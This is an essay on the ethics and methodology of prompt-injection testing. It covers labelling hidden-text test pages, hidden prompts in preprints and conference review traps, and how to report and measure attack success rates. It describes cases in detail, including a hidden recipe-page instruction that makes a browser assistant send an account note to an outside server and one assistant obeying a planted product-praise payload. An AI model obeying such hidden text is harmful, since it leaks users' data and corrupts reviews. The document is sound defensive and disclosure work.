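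A blind visitor using a screen reader could hear, partway through the recipe, the hidden instruction to look up a note in her account. The notice at the top of the page will prepare her if it is real text rather than an image. A short spoken warning just before the hidden lines would be better, because screen reader users often jump straight to the part they want.

The researcher could instead add the attribute `aria-hidden`, which makes screen readers skip an element. But some assistants read pages using the same accessibility information as screen readers, so the attribute might hide the payload from them and make a vulnerable product look safe. Her test with the number of servings would reveal this.

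### How a label can change the result

A real attacker would not label the hidden text. If the assistant being tested reads the researcher's label, the researcher is no longer testing the attack she means to report, and her results could overstate or understate the vulnerability.

The label may make the model more cautious, so that it refuses a payload it would otherwise have obeyed. It could also make the model more likely to obey, if it describes the payload as harmless or authorised and the model treats that as permission. If the label quotes the marker, an assistant may repeat the marker while summarising the label, without having obeyed the payload. The researcher can easily prevent this last error by leaving the marker out of the visible text. The other two are harder to avoid, because a useful label has to mention that the page is a test.

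Vyncke and colleagues faced a similar choice between putting a link inside a probe and putting a separate file on the sender's site. The link can cause equipment along the route to discard the probe, which distorts the measurement. The file avoids this problem, but some senders cannot provide one. Vyncke and colleagues also advise against marking probes with a special string, because networks might start treating those probes differently. Similarly, a vendor could train its model to recognise a standard label for prompt-injection tests, just as it could with a shared test phrase.

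Using an image, for instance, to show the notice only to people would hide it from blind visitors as well as from an assistant reading the source. If the researcher adds a text description for those visitors, the assistant can read it too.

**A private page without a label** gives the cleanest result, and it wrongs nobody if only the researcher can open it. Search Engine World came close to this in June 2026. It invented a brand of earbuds and wrote a fake review page with a hidden instruction to praise them. It gave each of twelve assistants a separate copy, with a unique tag to repeat, at a secret address that no other page linked to. The tester then asked an ordinary shopper's question that did not mention security.

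Nine assistants fetched the page. Mistral's assistant obeyed and added the praise and the tag to its summary. Claude, Grok and Kimi warned the user about the page, and Grok remarked that it looked like a test, although nothing on the page identified it as one. A model may therefore suspect a test even without a label. All but one of the assistants were run only once, which is not enough to conclude that those that did not obey can resist the injection.

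A labelled public page provides stronger evidence when the attack succeeds than when it fails. If an assistant obeys the payload even though it could read the label, the vulnerability is probably serious. If the assistant refuses, the researcher learns little, because an attacker would have left the label out.

A paired test measures the label's effect. The researcher makes two private copies of the recipe page that differ only in the label. She starts a fresh session for each trial and alternates between the copies so that a model update partway through affects both. If the assistant obeys the hidden instruction in 12 of 20 trials without the label and 4 of 20 with it, she gives the vendor both figures and treats 12 of 20 as the attack's success rate. A third copy, with an equally long notice about cookies instead of the label, would show whether the assistant had reacted to the label's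 meaning or just to extra text at the top of the page.

This triples the work, and most vendors need only the unlabelled figure. The paired test is most useful to a researcher who plans to publish a live demonstration. Readers who try the labelled page may find that the attack rarely works, and the researcher can then show them why.

**A notice given afterwards** works if the researcher knows everyone who took part. She might ask five colleagues to agree to a security test, have them try an assistant on a dozen of her pages without saying which one contains the payload, and explain everything at the end. This approach does not extend to hiding text from people who have not agreed to a test, as some academics have done to reviewers of their papers.

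On a public page, the researcher cannot know who to tell about the hidden content. *Prompt Injection Experiment* recorded 48 outside requests over its eleven days, including visits from crawlers belonging to OpenAI and Baidu. Those companies could read the results afterwards, but a person whose assistant had summarised one of the pages in the meantime would have had no reason to look for them. The researcher should therefore leave the label off only while access is closed, and add it before anyone else can reach the page.

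### Forged labels

One objection to labels is that an attacker can copy them word for word. If security tools applied looser checks to pages containing the words "authorised research", attackers would add those words. Attackers already make similar claims. One site in Unit 42's collection had hidden text that told shopping agents to buy a pair of running shoes at once, supposedly to avoid failing a product test. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports scripts, found in March, that contained hidden instructions meant to sway the company's AI-based detection systems.

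A label should inform people, but software should not trust a page more because of it. An assistant should handle the labelled recipe page exactly as it handles any other untrusted page, and a scanner that would have blocked the payload should still block it. Vyncke and colleagues apply the same rule to probes, saying that anyone who cannot or does not want to confirm what a probe says about itself should ignore the description.

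A label is more useful to a person than to a machine, because a person can check its claims. The reader can select the hidden text below the ingredients, see whether it contains the instructions the label describes, and find the address where the data would go. To confirm who wrote it, the reader needs the researcher's contact details from a source other than the label, such as an employer's website.

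The researcher can make this easier by listing her live test pages on a site that people already know is hers. The list also protects her if someone else puts her name on a page, because she can point out that the page isn't listed. Vyncke and colleagues warn that a malicious sender could blame a third party, who would then receive the angry emails.

Forging a visible label also has a drawback for the attacker, because it reveals to every visitor that the page contains hidden text, which most attackers try to conceal. An attacker would most likely forge a label to make a hosting company hesitate after a complaint. The host doesn't need to determine who wrote the label. If the page is collecting strangers' data, the host should take it offline regardless of the label.

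### What visitors learn from live demonstrations

Several public demonstrations already come with an explanation, and they differ a good deal in what they leave out.

Genbox's *Experiment* tests whether hidden text can influence AI search engines. A visible table lists the seven hidden instructions, where each one is and which crawlers can read it. Each instruction has its own nonsense word as a marker, and Genbox keeps these words out of the visible text so that an assistant cannot repeat them from the explanation. But the explanation is on the same page as the instructions, so an assistant that reads the instructions can also read that they are a test. Genbox plans to report serious findings to the affected companies' bounty programmes.

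One of Genbox's instructions is meant to affect answers to questions on other subjects. If it worked, someone who had never heard of Genbox could ask a chatbot a general question and get a nonsense word in the reply. That person would not see any label on the page. Their only protection is that the word is harmless, which is probably enough in this case.

Failure First offers twelve pages that look like research articles and contain hidden instructions to contact the researcher's server. Its index page explains this clearly and names the technique used on each, but visitors who arrive at one of the twelve from a search engine bypass the index. The scoring scheme gives its top grade to an attack that makes the agent send its system prompt, the conversation history or information about the user, which is far more than a demonstration needs. The index also gives the addresses for viewing and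 clearing the results, so unless those addresses require a password, any visitor could read what a stranger's agent had sent. One test page puts its instructions in attributes meant for screen readers, so blind visitors may hear them.

SafePrompt's *Hidden Text Injection* puts its explanation and its sample on separate pages. People who open the sample page see "Mary Had a Little Lamb", but an assistant that obeys the hidden text reports that SafePrompt, which the company sells, is the best tool for preventing prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues counted 1,040 hidden instructions promoting content or products, and someone who found the sample page without the explanation would reasonably take it for another such promotion. Hidden text that made the assistant output a neutral marker would have demonstrated the vulnerability equally well. Another SafePrompt article carries a "Security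 Research Disclosure", which describes its purpose as educational and defensive and its demonstrations as controlled.

| | Genbox | Failure First | SafePrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the explanation | Same page as the hidden text | Separate index | Separate article |
| Location of the hidden text | Listed for all seven instructions | Technique named for each page | General list of techniques |
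| Effect if an assistant obeys | Nonsense word in an answer | Contact with the researcher's server, possibly with user data | Praise for the company's product |
| Data recorded | Answers to Genbox's own queries | Test number, agent's name and whatever the agent sends | Not given |
| Plan for reporting to vendors | Yes | Not given | Not given |
| Removal date | Not given | Not given | Not given |

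A fourth design avoids some of these problems. joozio's *Agent Arena* describes a test page with ten hidden attacks. Visitors send their own agents to the page, then paste the agent's answer into a scorecard. A visitor who starts from the instructions chooses to take part before the agent reads anything, and can review the answer before submitting it.

### A label for the recipe page

The recipe-page researcher has reported her finding and is waiting for a fix. She has given the page's address to the vendor and two colleagues, and wants anyone else who obtains it to understand what the page is. Her name and address here are fictional.

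> This page contains hidden text written for AI systems. If you are reading it with an AI assistant, please close that conversation now. I am Marta Lindqvist, an independent security researcher (lentil-test@example.org), and I am testing whether a browser assistant will send information from a user's account to a website that the user has asked it to summarise. The hidden text comes after the list of ingredients, in the same colour as the background, and you can see it by selecting that part of the page. It asks the assistant to find a note called "lentil test note" in the user's account and to open an address on my server that includes the note's contents. If your assistant obeys, you will probably see a normal summary of the recipe. It should not find a note with that name in your account, but it may send something else by mistake. When my server receives a value that I created for the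 test, it stores the value, the time and the trial number. If it receives anything else, it keeps only the time and the name of the assistant. My hosting company stores visitors' IP addresses for seven days. I placed the text on 30 November 2026, reported the problem to the company that makes the assistant on 2 December, and will remove the text by 18 December. I will not name the product or print the exact words of the hidden text here until the embargo ends.

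The label contains neither a marker nor a test value, so an assistant that quotes it will not trigger a false success. The label also does not describe the test as safe, because a reader can judge that from the details and an assistant should not rely on the researcher's word.

She puts a shorter version in the source, directly before the hidden lines:

> This is a security test by Marta Lindqvist, lentil-test@example.org. The next element contains text written for AI systems. The full notice is at the top of the page. The test is due for removal by 18 December 2026.

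The vendor's analysts should not use this copy to measure the attack, since their assistant would read the notice. She sends them a second, unlabelled copy as a file to open on their own systems, so that the assistant reads only what an attacker would have shown it. She puts the information from the notice in the covering message so that the analysts know what they have received.

On 18 December she replaces the hidden lines and both notices with a sentence saying what the page used to contain and when she removed it. Archived copies will still show the old label, so she should keep the contact address working long after the page is gone.

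## Hidden instructions placed without telling the reader

The recipe-page researcher can label her page because she has other ways to get a clean result. Some authors, conference organisers and companies have hidden instructions in documents without telling readers, and later defended this as a test, a protest or a protection. To judge such a defence, it helps to ask who could have agreed to the hidden text, who was worse off because of it, what the people who hid it had put on record beforehand, and whether they disclosed it afterwards.

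### Requests for praise in research preprints

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* revealed that 17 preprints (research papers posted online before peer review) contained hidden requests for favourable reviews. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. The requests were in white or tiny text and could work only if a reviewer gave the paper to an AI system.

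One co-author, at the South Korean university KAIST, called the hidden text inappropriate and promised to withdraw the paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Another, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended it as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". The professor presented the text as a check on rule-breaking, because many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI this way.

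*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identifies 18 papers with hidden prompts and compares their wording. Ten prompts asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three outlined the whole review, including which trivial weaknesses to mention. All 18 favoured the authors. Lin argues that a genuine trap for reviewers who use AI would ask for something neutral or obviously wrong, such as a review of a different paper.

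Most of these requests would also have failed as traps, because a favourable review produced by hidden text looks much like one from a person who admired the paper. The three outlines might have left recognisable wording, but they also told the model to argue for acceptance. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* suggested asking for a quotation from the film *The Princess Bride*, which would have given the author something to report to the organisers.

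According to Gelman, some authors later replaced their preprints with versions that no longer contained the hidden text, although the old versions stayed online. This also counts against the defence, because someone running a test would have had a reason to keep the text and publish the result. Gelman traces the idea to a social-media post and a paper from late 2024, both of which explored it to expose the weakness. Lin suspects that many authors copied a template, since the wording is often identical, and so calls the practice questionable without assuming that everyone meant to deceive.

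*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes an author with a more sympathetic reason, who began hiding prompts in response to AI-written reviews. One reviewer had ignored follow-up questions and recommended rejection while the other two leaned towards acceptance, and the editors did not bring in anyone else. A repost by Philosophy News adds that a conference later rejected one of the author's papers for "scientific misconduct", though its policy did not explicitly forbid hidden prompts. The author had not consulted the co-authors before adding the text, so they had a paper rejected over something they had not agreed to, though they supported the author afterwards.

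ICML responded to the 2025 discoveries with a statement in its *Publication Ethics*. It considers a hidden request for a favourable review misconduct even if the reviewer is breaking the rules by using AI, just as an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer must not take it. ICML accepts hidden text meant only to detect AI use. It found hidden requests for favourable reviews in a handful of accepted papers, but the conference was about a week away and it judged rejection too severe. It contacted the authors and reported them to its oversight committee and board.

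### Two random phrases in every paper

The following year, ICML itself hid text in the submissions. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, had announced two sets of rules for reviewers in December 2025. Policy A banned language models entirely, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who chose it or said they would accept either policy.

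*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers then checked compliance. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If both appeared in a Policy A review, a person read the review to check that the reviewer was not just pointing out the hidden text.

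The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, belonging to 398 people who were reviewing in connection with their own submissions.

ICML has a much better claim than the preprint authors to have been running a test. Two random phrases do not help or harm the paper under review. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) had also publicly described the method about a year before ICML used it. *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, also by Rao, Kumar and colleagues, found no false positives when the method was tested on more than 38,000 human-written reviews from another conference. Nihar Shah, one of the method's inventors, was ICML's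 scientific integrity chair, so he had a stake in the method's success, but other researchers could read and criticise the work.

The calculated chance that ICML wrongly flagged even one Policy A review is 0.0001. This covers reviewers who used the phrases by coincidence, which is very unlikely because the phrases were chosen at random. It does not obviously cover a reviewer who found the instruction and copied the phrases in as a joke, so the human check still mattered.

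The earlier research explains the method's purpose, but not how ICML would use it. The ICML policy warned reviewers that their own papers could be rejected if they broke their assigned rules, and announced a randomised experiment comparing the two policies. It did not mention hidden text. Reviewers had therefore agreed to the rules and knew the possible penalty, but did not know how the organisers would check compliance. Authors had agreed to even less, yet the organisers put instructions into their papers. When ICML rejected a paper because of one person's reviewing, the rejection also penalised any co-authors.

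On 18 March, just six days after reviews were due, ICML's organisers published an account of what they had done. It described the method and its weaknesses and gave the numbers. On 26 March they added the error rate and corrected a mistake about how many of the flagged reviewers had papers of their own. They do not mention a way for reviewers to contest a finding, and the lack of one would be a serious omission.

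### Reviewers who blamed the authors

Hidden text can also cast suspicion on authors who did not put it there. ICML told reviewers that authors must not use prompt injection and asked them to report anything suspicious. One reviewer wrote on the Reddit forum r/MachineLearning that they had been about to report the first paper in their batch when they found similar text in all the others. Two days after reviewing began, ICML added that it would not penalise papers whose hidden prompts only tried to detect AI use, but a reviewer who had not seen the update could still think badly of a paper.

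NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in papers under review in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer rejected the first paper he was reviewing because he thought its authors had planted the instructions. He withdrew his flag on the paper after finding similar text in a second one and reading a discussion online. Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which can make hidden text visible, and he broke no rule by finding it.

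The NeurIPS committee replied individually to reviewers who noticed the text and told them not to penalise the papers. Those replies do not help an author whose reviewer notices the text, says nothing and gives a lower score. The two phrases that The Transmitter quotes are also not very distinctive. "The claims of the paper" could appear in any human review, so the method's accuracy would depend on how NeurIPS combined such phrases and checked the results.

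A July 2026 journal editorial, *"Give only a Positive Review". What does Peer Review still certify?*, objects that ICML used the same technique as the authors it was trying to stop, since both wrote to a machine and bypassed the human reviewer. This is fair, but it gives too little weight to what the hidden text asked for. A request for praise changes the judgement that peer review exists to provide, which a request for a random phrase does not do. The editorial is more persuasive when it questions the method's durability, because the method works only while models obey hidden text. In ICML's tests before the deadline, most models did so more than 80% of the time, and vendors are trying to lower that figure.

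The editorial also raises the concern that detection harms non-native English speakers who use language tools. This concern applies more to software that guesses whether AI wrote a passage, and ICML did not use such software. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to correct a few sentences, without giving it the paper, would not have triggered the hidden instruction.

### Eye Security's forgotten warning

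Eye Security put hidden warnings in its documents to protect its own data. Van Doorn writes that just before the summer holiday in 2025, staff quietly added the text to the settings for exporting the company's internal wiki pages as PDFs, then forgot about it. Weeks later, the employee who had configured the warning asked an approved AI tool to summarise the notes of a meeting he had missed, and the summary opened with the warning.

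The warning did very little harm and, unusually, revealed itself whenever it worked. It named the company and gave the reader a contact. But the hidden text also included an instruction for the AI tool to stop processing the document if it could, so a colleague with a legitimate reason for using the tool might have received no summary. The company could easily have told its own employees in advance, since a reminder about confidential data works even when people expect it, but it could not have obtained consent from every client who might later receive one of the PDFs.

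Van Doorn also tested instructions telling the AI tool to contact Eye Security's server, so that the company would learn when someone had shared a document. Many tools refused to respond when asked to visit a link, though ChatGPT would load the company's logo from a remote address. Unlike a warning, which informs the person using the tool about a risk, a request to the company's server lets an employer see what that person is doing. Employees should know about such monitoring before it starts. Eye Security published its experiment in October 2025, which informed the public but not necessarily everyone who had opened a file.

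### Jokes and protests on personal sites

People have hidden messages to AI systems on their own websites since at least early 2023. The researcher Mark Riedl used one to get Microsoft's Bing to describe him as an expert on time travel, according to Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (2025). Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* shows that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan hid a request on his page for AI systems to output the word "cow". This gave him a clear demonstration, though a visitor who asked an AI system about him might have received one odd word in the answer.

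Eric Bailey's blog, which contains the "cabbage" request, is closer to a protest. If a model followed the request, its summary would be useless. Search Engine Land's contributor found that the text had no effect on ChatGPT or Perplexity. Bailey also marked the text so that screen readers would skip it, which many security researchers forget to do.

Dataprovider.com's *Hidden prompts in HTML* reports similar jokes on other sites, including requests to recommend a recipe or rewrite the page as poetry. Visitors have not agreed to this, but the owner is writing on her own site and the joke usually takes a few seconds of their time, so a formal record made beforehand would be excessive. This reasoning does not hold if the text makes an assistant give false information or act in someone's account, because the visitor may rely on the result without knowing there was a joke. An owner who simply objects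 to AI readers can say so in visible text, since an objection does not need to be a surprise.

### What deception studies require

Psychologists sometimes mislead the people they study, because participants who know the purpose of an experiment may behave differently. An ethics board normally reviews the plan first. It asks whether the researcher could learn the same thing without deception and whether the risk to participants is small, and it usually expects the researcher to explain the deception afterwards. Participants generally know they are in a study, even if they do not know its purpose.

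NeurIPS (2026) follows similar rules for its formal experiments. According to its handbook, an independent ethics board approves all of them, and the organisers announce them through blog posts and, where relevant, consent forms. In one 2026 experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigned reviewers to work without AI, with an AI assistant, or with an assistant and more structured guidance. Only reviewers and authors who had consented took part, and the organisers replaced identities with random strings. NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers without asking the reviewers or the authors.

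Organisers can reply that the hidden text was enforcement, not research. An invigilator does not ask students for consent before watching for cheating, and ICML's reviewers had promised not to use language models. This answers the consent objection well, but it makes fairness more important. Participants in a deception study normally face no penalty for their behaviour, whereas ICML's reviewers could have a paper rejected. People who use hidden text to punish others therefore need stronger evidence than researchers do, and they need to provide an independent check and a way to appeal.

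A security researcher is rarely enforcing a rule that anyone has accepted. If she hides text to see whether people's assistants will obey it, those people are much more like research participants than students in an exam, so she should follow the stricter rules on consent.

### How much secrecy a test needs

Advance notice can ruin a test, because a reviewer who knows about hidden instructions can delete them, crop the page they are on, or rewrite the chatbot's review. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it could not discuss its prompts in detail without making them less effective. Honest reviewers lose little by not knowing, and authors gain if fewer reviewers use a chatbot to do their reviewing. Shah says that researchers gave ICML's exercise "overwhelming support", though people whose papers ICML rejected may have been reluctant to complain in public.

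Auer objects that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, found the hidden text in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own. She adds that the trap will not solve the larger problems of peer review. Organisers can answer that undisclosed AI reviews also damage trust. They can less easily defend their silence about the trap, which caused authors to be wrongly suspected.

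ICML's figures suggest that much of the secrecy was unnecessary. Agarwal and colleagues say the hidden text was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, yet it still caught 795 reviews. Nobody knows how many other reviewers heard about it and evaded it, so secrecy may still have had some value. But the organisers could have announced that every paper might contain hidden text and kept only the phrases secret. Reviewers would then have known not to blame the authors, and some might have decided to write their own reviews.

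A company testing its staff's AI tools can likewise tell employees that it will place some harmless test documents in shared folders during the next month, without identifying the documents. Employees may be a little more careful as a result, so the test could slightly understate the risk, but they will know whom to ask if something looks wrong.

### A test that cannot carry a label

Suppose a company hires the recipe-page researcher to find out whether the assistant its staff use obeys hidden text in ordinary files. She wants to put the lentil soup recipe, unlabelled, in a folder that twenty employees use. The company can authorise her to test its systems, but the employees have not agreed to the test, so she needs a substitute for the label.

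Before placing the file, she writes a protocol that gives the exact hidden text, the folder, who can open it and the test dates. She also includes what would count as success, what she will record, what would make her stop, and when she will tell the employees. The payload should send only an invented value, as in her earlier demonstration. If the company wants to know which employees triggered it, she should include that in the protocol, and she should refuse if managers intend to punish them.

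She then gives the protocol to someone who has no stake in the outcome. At a university this would be the ethics board. An independent researcher could use a lawyer or a colleague at another organisation, preferably one who is willing to object. She could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. When she later releases the protocol, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that she has not rewritten it. A person who has read the protocol is a better safeguard than a hash, because that person can object to the plan and a hash does not prove that she wrote only one protocol.

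A protocol shows what a researcher intended, but it does not make a bad plan acceptable. Even if a preprint author had lodged a plan to ask for praise, the hidden text would still have corrupted the review. Protocols are useful because authors must explain in advance how the hidden text will answer the research question, and a request for praise would have been very hard to explain.

When the test ends, she removes the file and writes to all twenty employees, including those whose assistants ignored the hidden text. Some may have copied the recipe into other documents, where the hidden lines could still be active. She tells them what the text was meant to make their assistants do, what her server recorded and how to contact her, and she corrects any false information the test put into their work. She doesn't have to wait for the vendor's embargo to end, because she can explain what happened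 in their sessions without revealing how to repeat the attack.

All of this depends on her knowing who can open the file. If employees can forward it to customers, or the whole company can open the folder, she cannot be sure of reaching everyone afterwards and should use a folder that fewer people can open or label the recipe.

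## Writing the report and stating how often the attack works

The researcher with the recipe page now has to describe her attack clearly enough that someone at the vendor who has never seen it can repeat it and judge how serious it is. A report on an ordinary software flaw is a good model for most of this, but it doesn't cover how to report a result that changes between attempts.

*Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) includes a template for reporting ordinary flaws and used it to report 53 bugs that AI found. Each report gave the version tested, the affected component, the smallest input that triggered the bug, the commands to build and run the program, and the stack trace, which lists the functions running when the program failed. The submitters also reran every test on the latest version and disclosed AI's role. Maintainers reached a definite verdict on 39 reports and accepted 37. Without a comparison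 group, nobody can tell how much the template helped, but it evidently gave maintainers enough information to assess most of the bugs.

To repeat the recipe-page attack, an analyst also needs to know what the user asked, what data the assistant could reach, where and when the researcher ran the test, and how many attempts failed.

### What to put in it

Suppose the researcher runs 40 trials on 1 December 2026, and the random value reaches her server in 26 of them. Her report might contain these entries, all invented:

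| Item | Entry for the recipe page |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Browser assistant, extension version 4.2 |
| Model | Name as it appears in the assistant's menu; exact version not visible |
| Access route | Extension in a desktop browser, signed in to a free account |
| Settings | Defaults, with memory off and only the notes service connected |
| Date and time | 1 December 2026, 09:00 to 13:00 UTC |
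| Region | Sweden |
| Hidden content | Exact text in an attached file; it asks for one named note and an address containing the note's contents |
| Method of hiding | Text in the background colour, after the ingredients |
| User's request | "Summarise this page" |
| Expected behaviour | Return the ingredients and method, and open no other address |
| Observed behaviour | Normal summary, plus a visit to the researcher's server carrying the value; no click or warning |
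| Harm shown | One invented value left a test account; email not tested |
| Trials and successes | 40 trials in fresh sessions, 26 successes |
| Suggested remedies | Block addresses that contain account data, or ask the user before opening them |

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that one model may come in several versions and modes and be available through several products. To fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, because location can affect which laws apply. Most of the forms in the survey ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

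A good report can fail if it doesn't name the model tested. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, a post on a security blog, describes a coding tool that offered several models. The tool's own model could read invisible characters but could not yet interpret them as instructions, while other models reliably did. An analyst who tested only the tool's own model would have found nothing wrong.

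If the researcher gives exact times, the vendor can look up which version of an online model answered her. A session identifier, if the product displays one, is even better because it lets the vendor find the conversation in its logs.

She should send the hidden content as a file instead of pasting it into the form, because the form may remove invisible characters or change the spacing. A hash of the file lets the analyst confirm that it arrived unaltered. If she used invisible Unicode characters, she should also list their code points, since the analyst cannot see them.

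Remedies are most useful when the vendor can test each one separately. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* lists three suggestions made to Amazon: remove or neutralise invisible characters before processing any input, add automatic detection of suspicious Unicode, and fix the flaw that let an attacker run code. Removing text that matches the background colour would be harder than removing invisible characters, because the assistant would have to work out how the page looks.

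### The range around 26 out of 40

The researcher's observed success rate is 26 ÷ 40, or 65%. Another 40 trials would probably give a somewhat different figure, so she should also give a range for the underlying rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small numbers of trials. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

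> [ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] ÷ [ 1 + z²/n ]

With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 40, this becomes (0.698 ± 0.155) ÷ 1.096, so the interval runs from 49.5% to 78%. A 95% confidence method produces intervals that contain the true rate about 95 times in 100.

OpenAI's programme requires an attack to work at least half the time, and this result does not firmly establish that hers does. The shorter textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a range of 50.2% to 79.8%, with the lower limit just above the threshold. A one-sided version of Wilson's method, which tests only whether the rate is high enough, also gives a lower limit above the threshold, at 52%. If the choice of formula determines whether the attack qualifies, she needs more trials.

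The textbook formula is also unreliable when the observed success rate is at or near 0% or 100%. After ten successes in ten trials, it gives a range of 100% to 100%, as though failure were impossible. Wilson's interval for the same result is 72% to 100%.

If she plans a new set of 100 trials and 65 succeed, the interval narrows to between 55% and 74%, well above the threshold. An attack with an observed rate of 55% would need 385 trials for its interval to clear the threshold, and few researchers will want to run that many by hand.

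The researcher has to choose the number of trials before starting. If she stops as soon as the success rate looks good, the rate she reports will tend to be too high. She should also decide beforehand how to count trials in which the assistant times out or never reads the page. She can reasonably leave those out if she reports how many there were.

### What the percentage measures

The interval covers only chance variation between trials run under the same conditions. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) points out that a measured rate depends on the model and also on how the tester tries to produce the behaviour, what the tester counts as success, which attacks are under study and how the tester samples them. The 65% therefore applies only to the one page, request and set of settings tested that morning.

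Scoring mistakes can distort it badly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for the rate that a tester should expect to observe:

> observed rate = (share of real successes counted) × (true rate) + (share of failures wrongly counted) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a researcher hides an instruction to output "purple lentil seven" and searches the assistant's answers for the phrase. The attack works in 30% of trials, and in half of the others the assistant quotes the phrase while warning the user about it. The search matches both kinds of answer, so the measured success rate is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 65%. Running another 60 trials would make her more confident in this rate without correcting the error.

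The recipe page largely avoids this problem because the random value is very unlikely to reach the server by accident. Attacks that change only the output need more care. If hidden text is meant to make an assistant misstate a figure, the researcher should run the same request on a copy of the document without that text, since the assistant may make the mistake anyway.

Chouldechova and colleagues also show that scoring errors can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, an attack succeeds half the time against both systems, and an automatic judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured success rates average 60% and 46%. A researcher who uses a model to score her trials should read a sample of its verdicts for each product before writing that one is safer.

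### Choosing the best of many payloads

The researcher probably tried several wordings before settling on her hidden text. Using the one that worked best is fine, because attackers also try several, but it is a mistake to report the score she used to choose it.

If she tries 20 wordings ten times each, and each wording works 40% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds six times or more and about a 68% chance that at least one succeeds seven times or more. She would very likely pick a wording that appeared to work 60% or 70% of the time, even though it was no better than the others. That wording would seem to meet OpenAI's threshold, though all 20 fall short of it.

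To correct this, she takes the winning wording, discards its first ten results, and runs 40 new trials with nothing changed. If its true success rate is 40%, she should expect about 16 successes. She then reports the result of the new trials and mentions that she chose the wording from 20 candidates, so the vendor knows how much effort the attack took.

A different mistake is to count an attack as successful if any of several attempts works. Chouldechova and colleagues found this in published research on jailbreaks. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The rival's rate was based on one response to each prompt, while the

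 study's own method had 392 responses to each prompt and in effect succeeded if any of them was harmful. With 392 attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 ordinary harmful prompts, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each. They set the model's randomness very high, and 83% of the prompts worked at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although the two teams used different judges. The model is very old now, but repeating a prompt can raise the chance of at least one success on any system that gives variable answers.

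The chance of at least one success still matters if a victim's assistant will read the page repeatedly. An attack that works on 5% of visits has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent visits. The researcher can report both numbers as long as she labels each one.

### Helping the vendor to repeat it

Under the scheme that Cattell and colleagues propose, a vendor may reject a report or request more data if the report's examples are incomplete or biased. They warn that a vendor might also reject a valid report by saying that the system is operating within its normal error rate, a claim that outsiders cannot check. To address this, they suggest a panel of independent adjudicators who could look at the vendor's private data.

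Without such a panel, the researcher can still make an unfair rejection harder by telling the analyst how many attempts to make. If the attack works 65% of the time, two attempts in a row will both fail 12% of the time, but three attempts give a 96% chance of seeing it work at least once. An attack that works one time in ten needs 29 attempts for about the same chance, and one that works one time in a hundred needs 299, which is also the number Kaur gives when testing for equally rare behaviour in a safety test. The same calculation applies to retesting a fix.

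### FLARE-AI and the trouble with forms

A researcher who wants to warn several companies has to fit the same information into several different forms. Of the 12 reporting systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey, OpenAI's system on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had the shortest form (7 fields) and MITRE's database of attacks on AI had the longest (53). Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

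FLARE-AI is an open-source website that turns one set of answers into a report for many recipients. Its designers took advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC. Experts who file reports asked for a short form, while those who receive them asked for more detail. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only those that fit the case.

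The form has eight steps. The first has three yes/no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether child sexual abuse material is involved. If such material is involved, the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the report. The recipe-page researcher would answer no, yes and no. In the second step she enters her contact details and the affected system. She then describes the flaw, its effects and her evidence, and in the eighth step she downloads the report and chooses who should receive it.

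The website keeps no copy of reports by default, which is sensible because a central store of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers. It produces each report in a structured format that other organisations' software can read, and can convert the report to suit a particular recipient.

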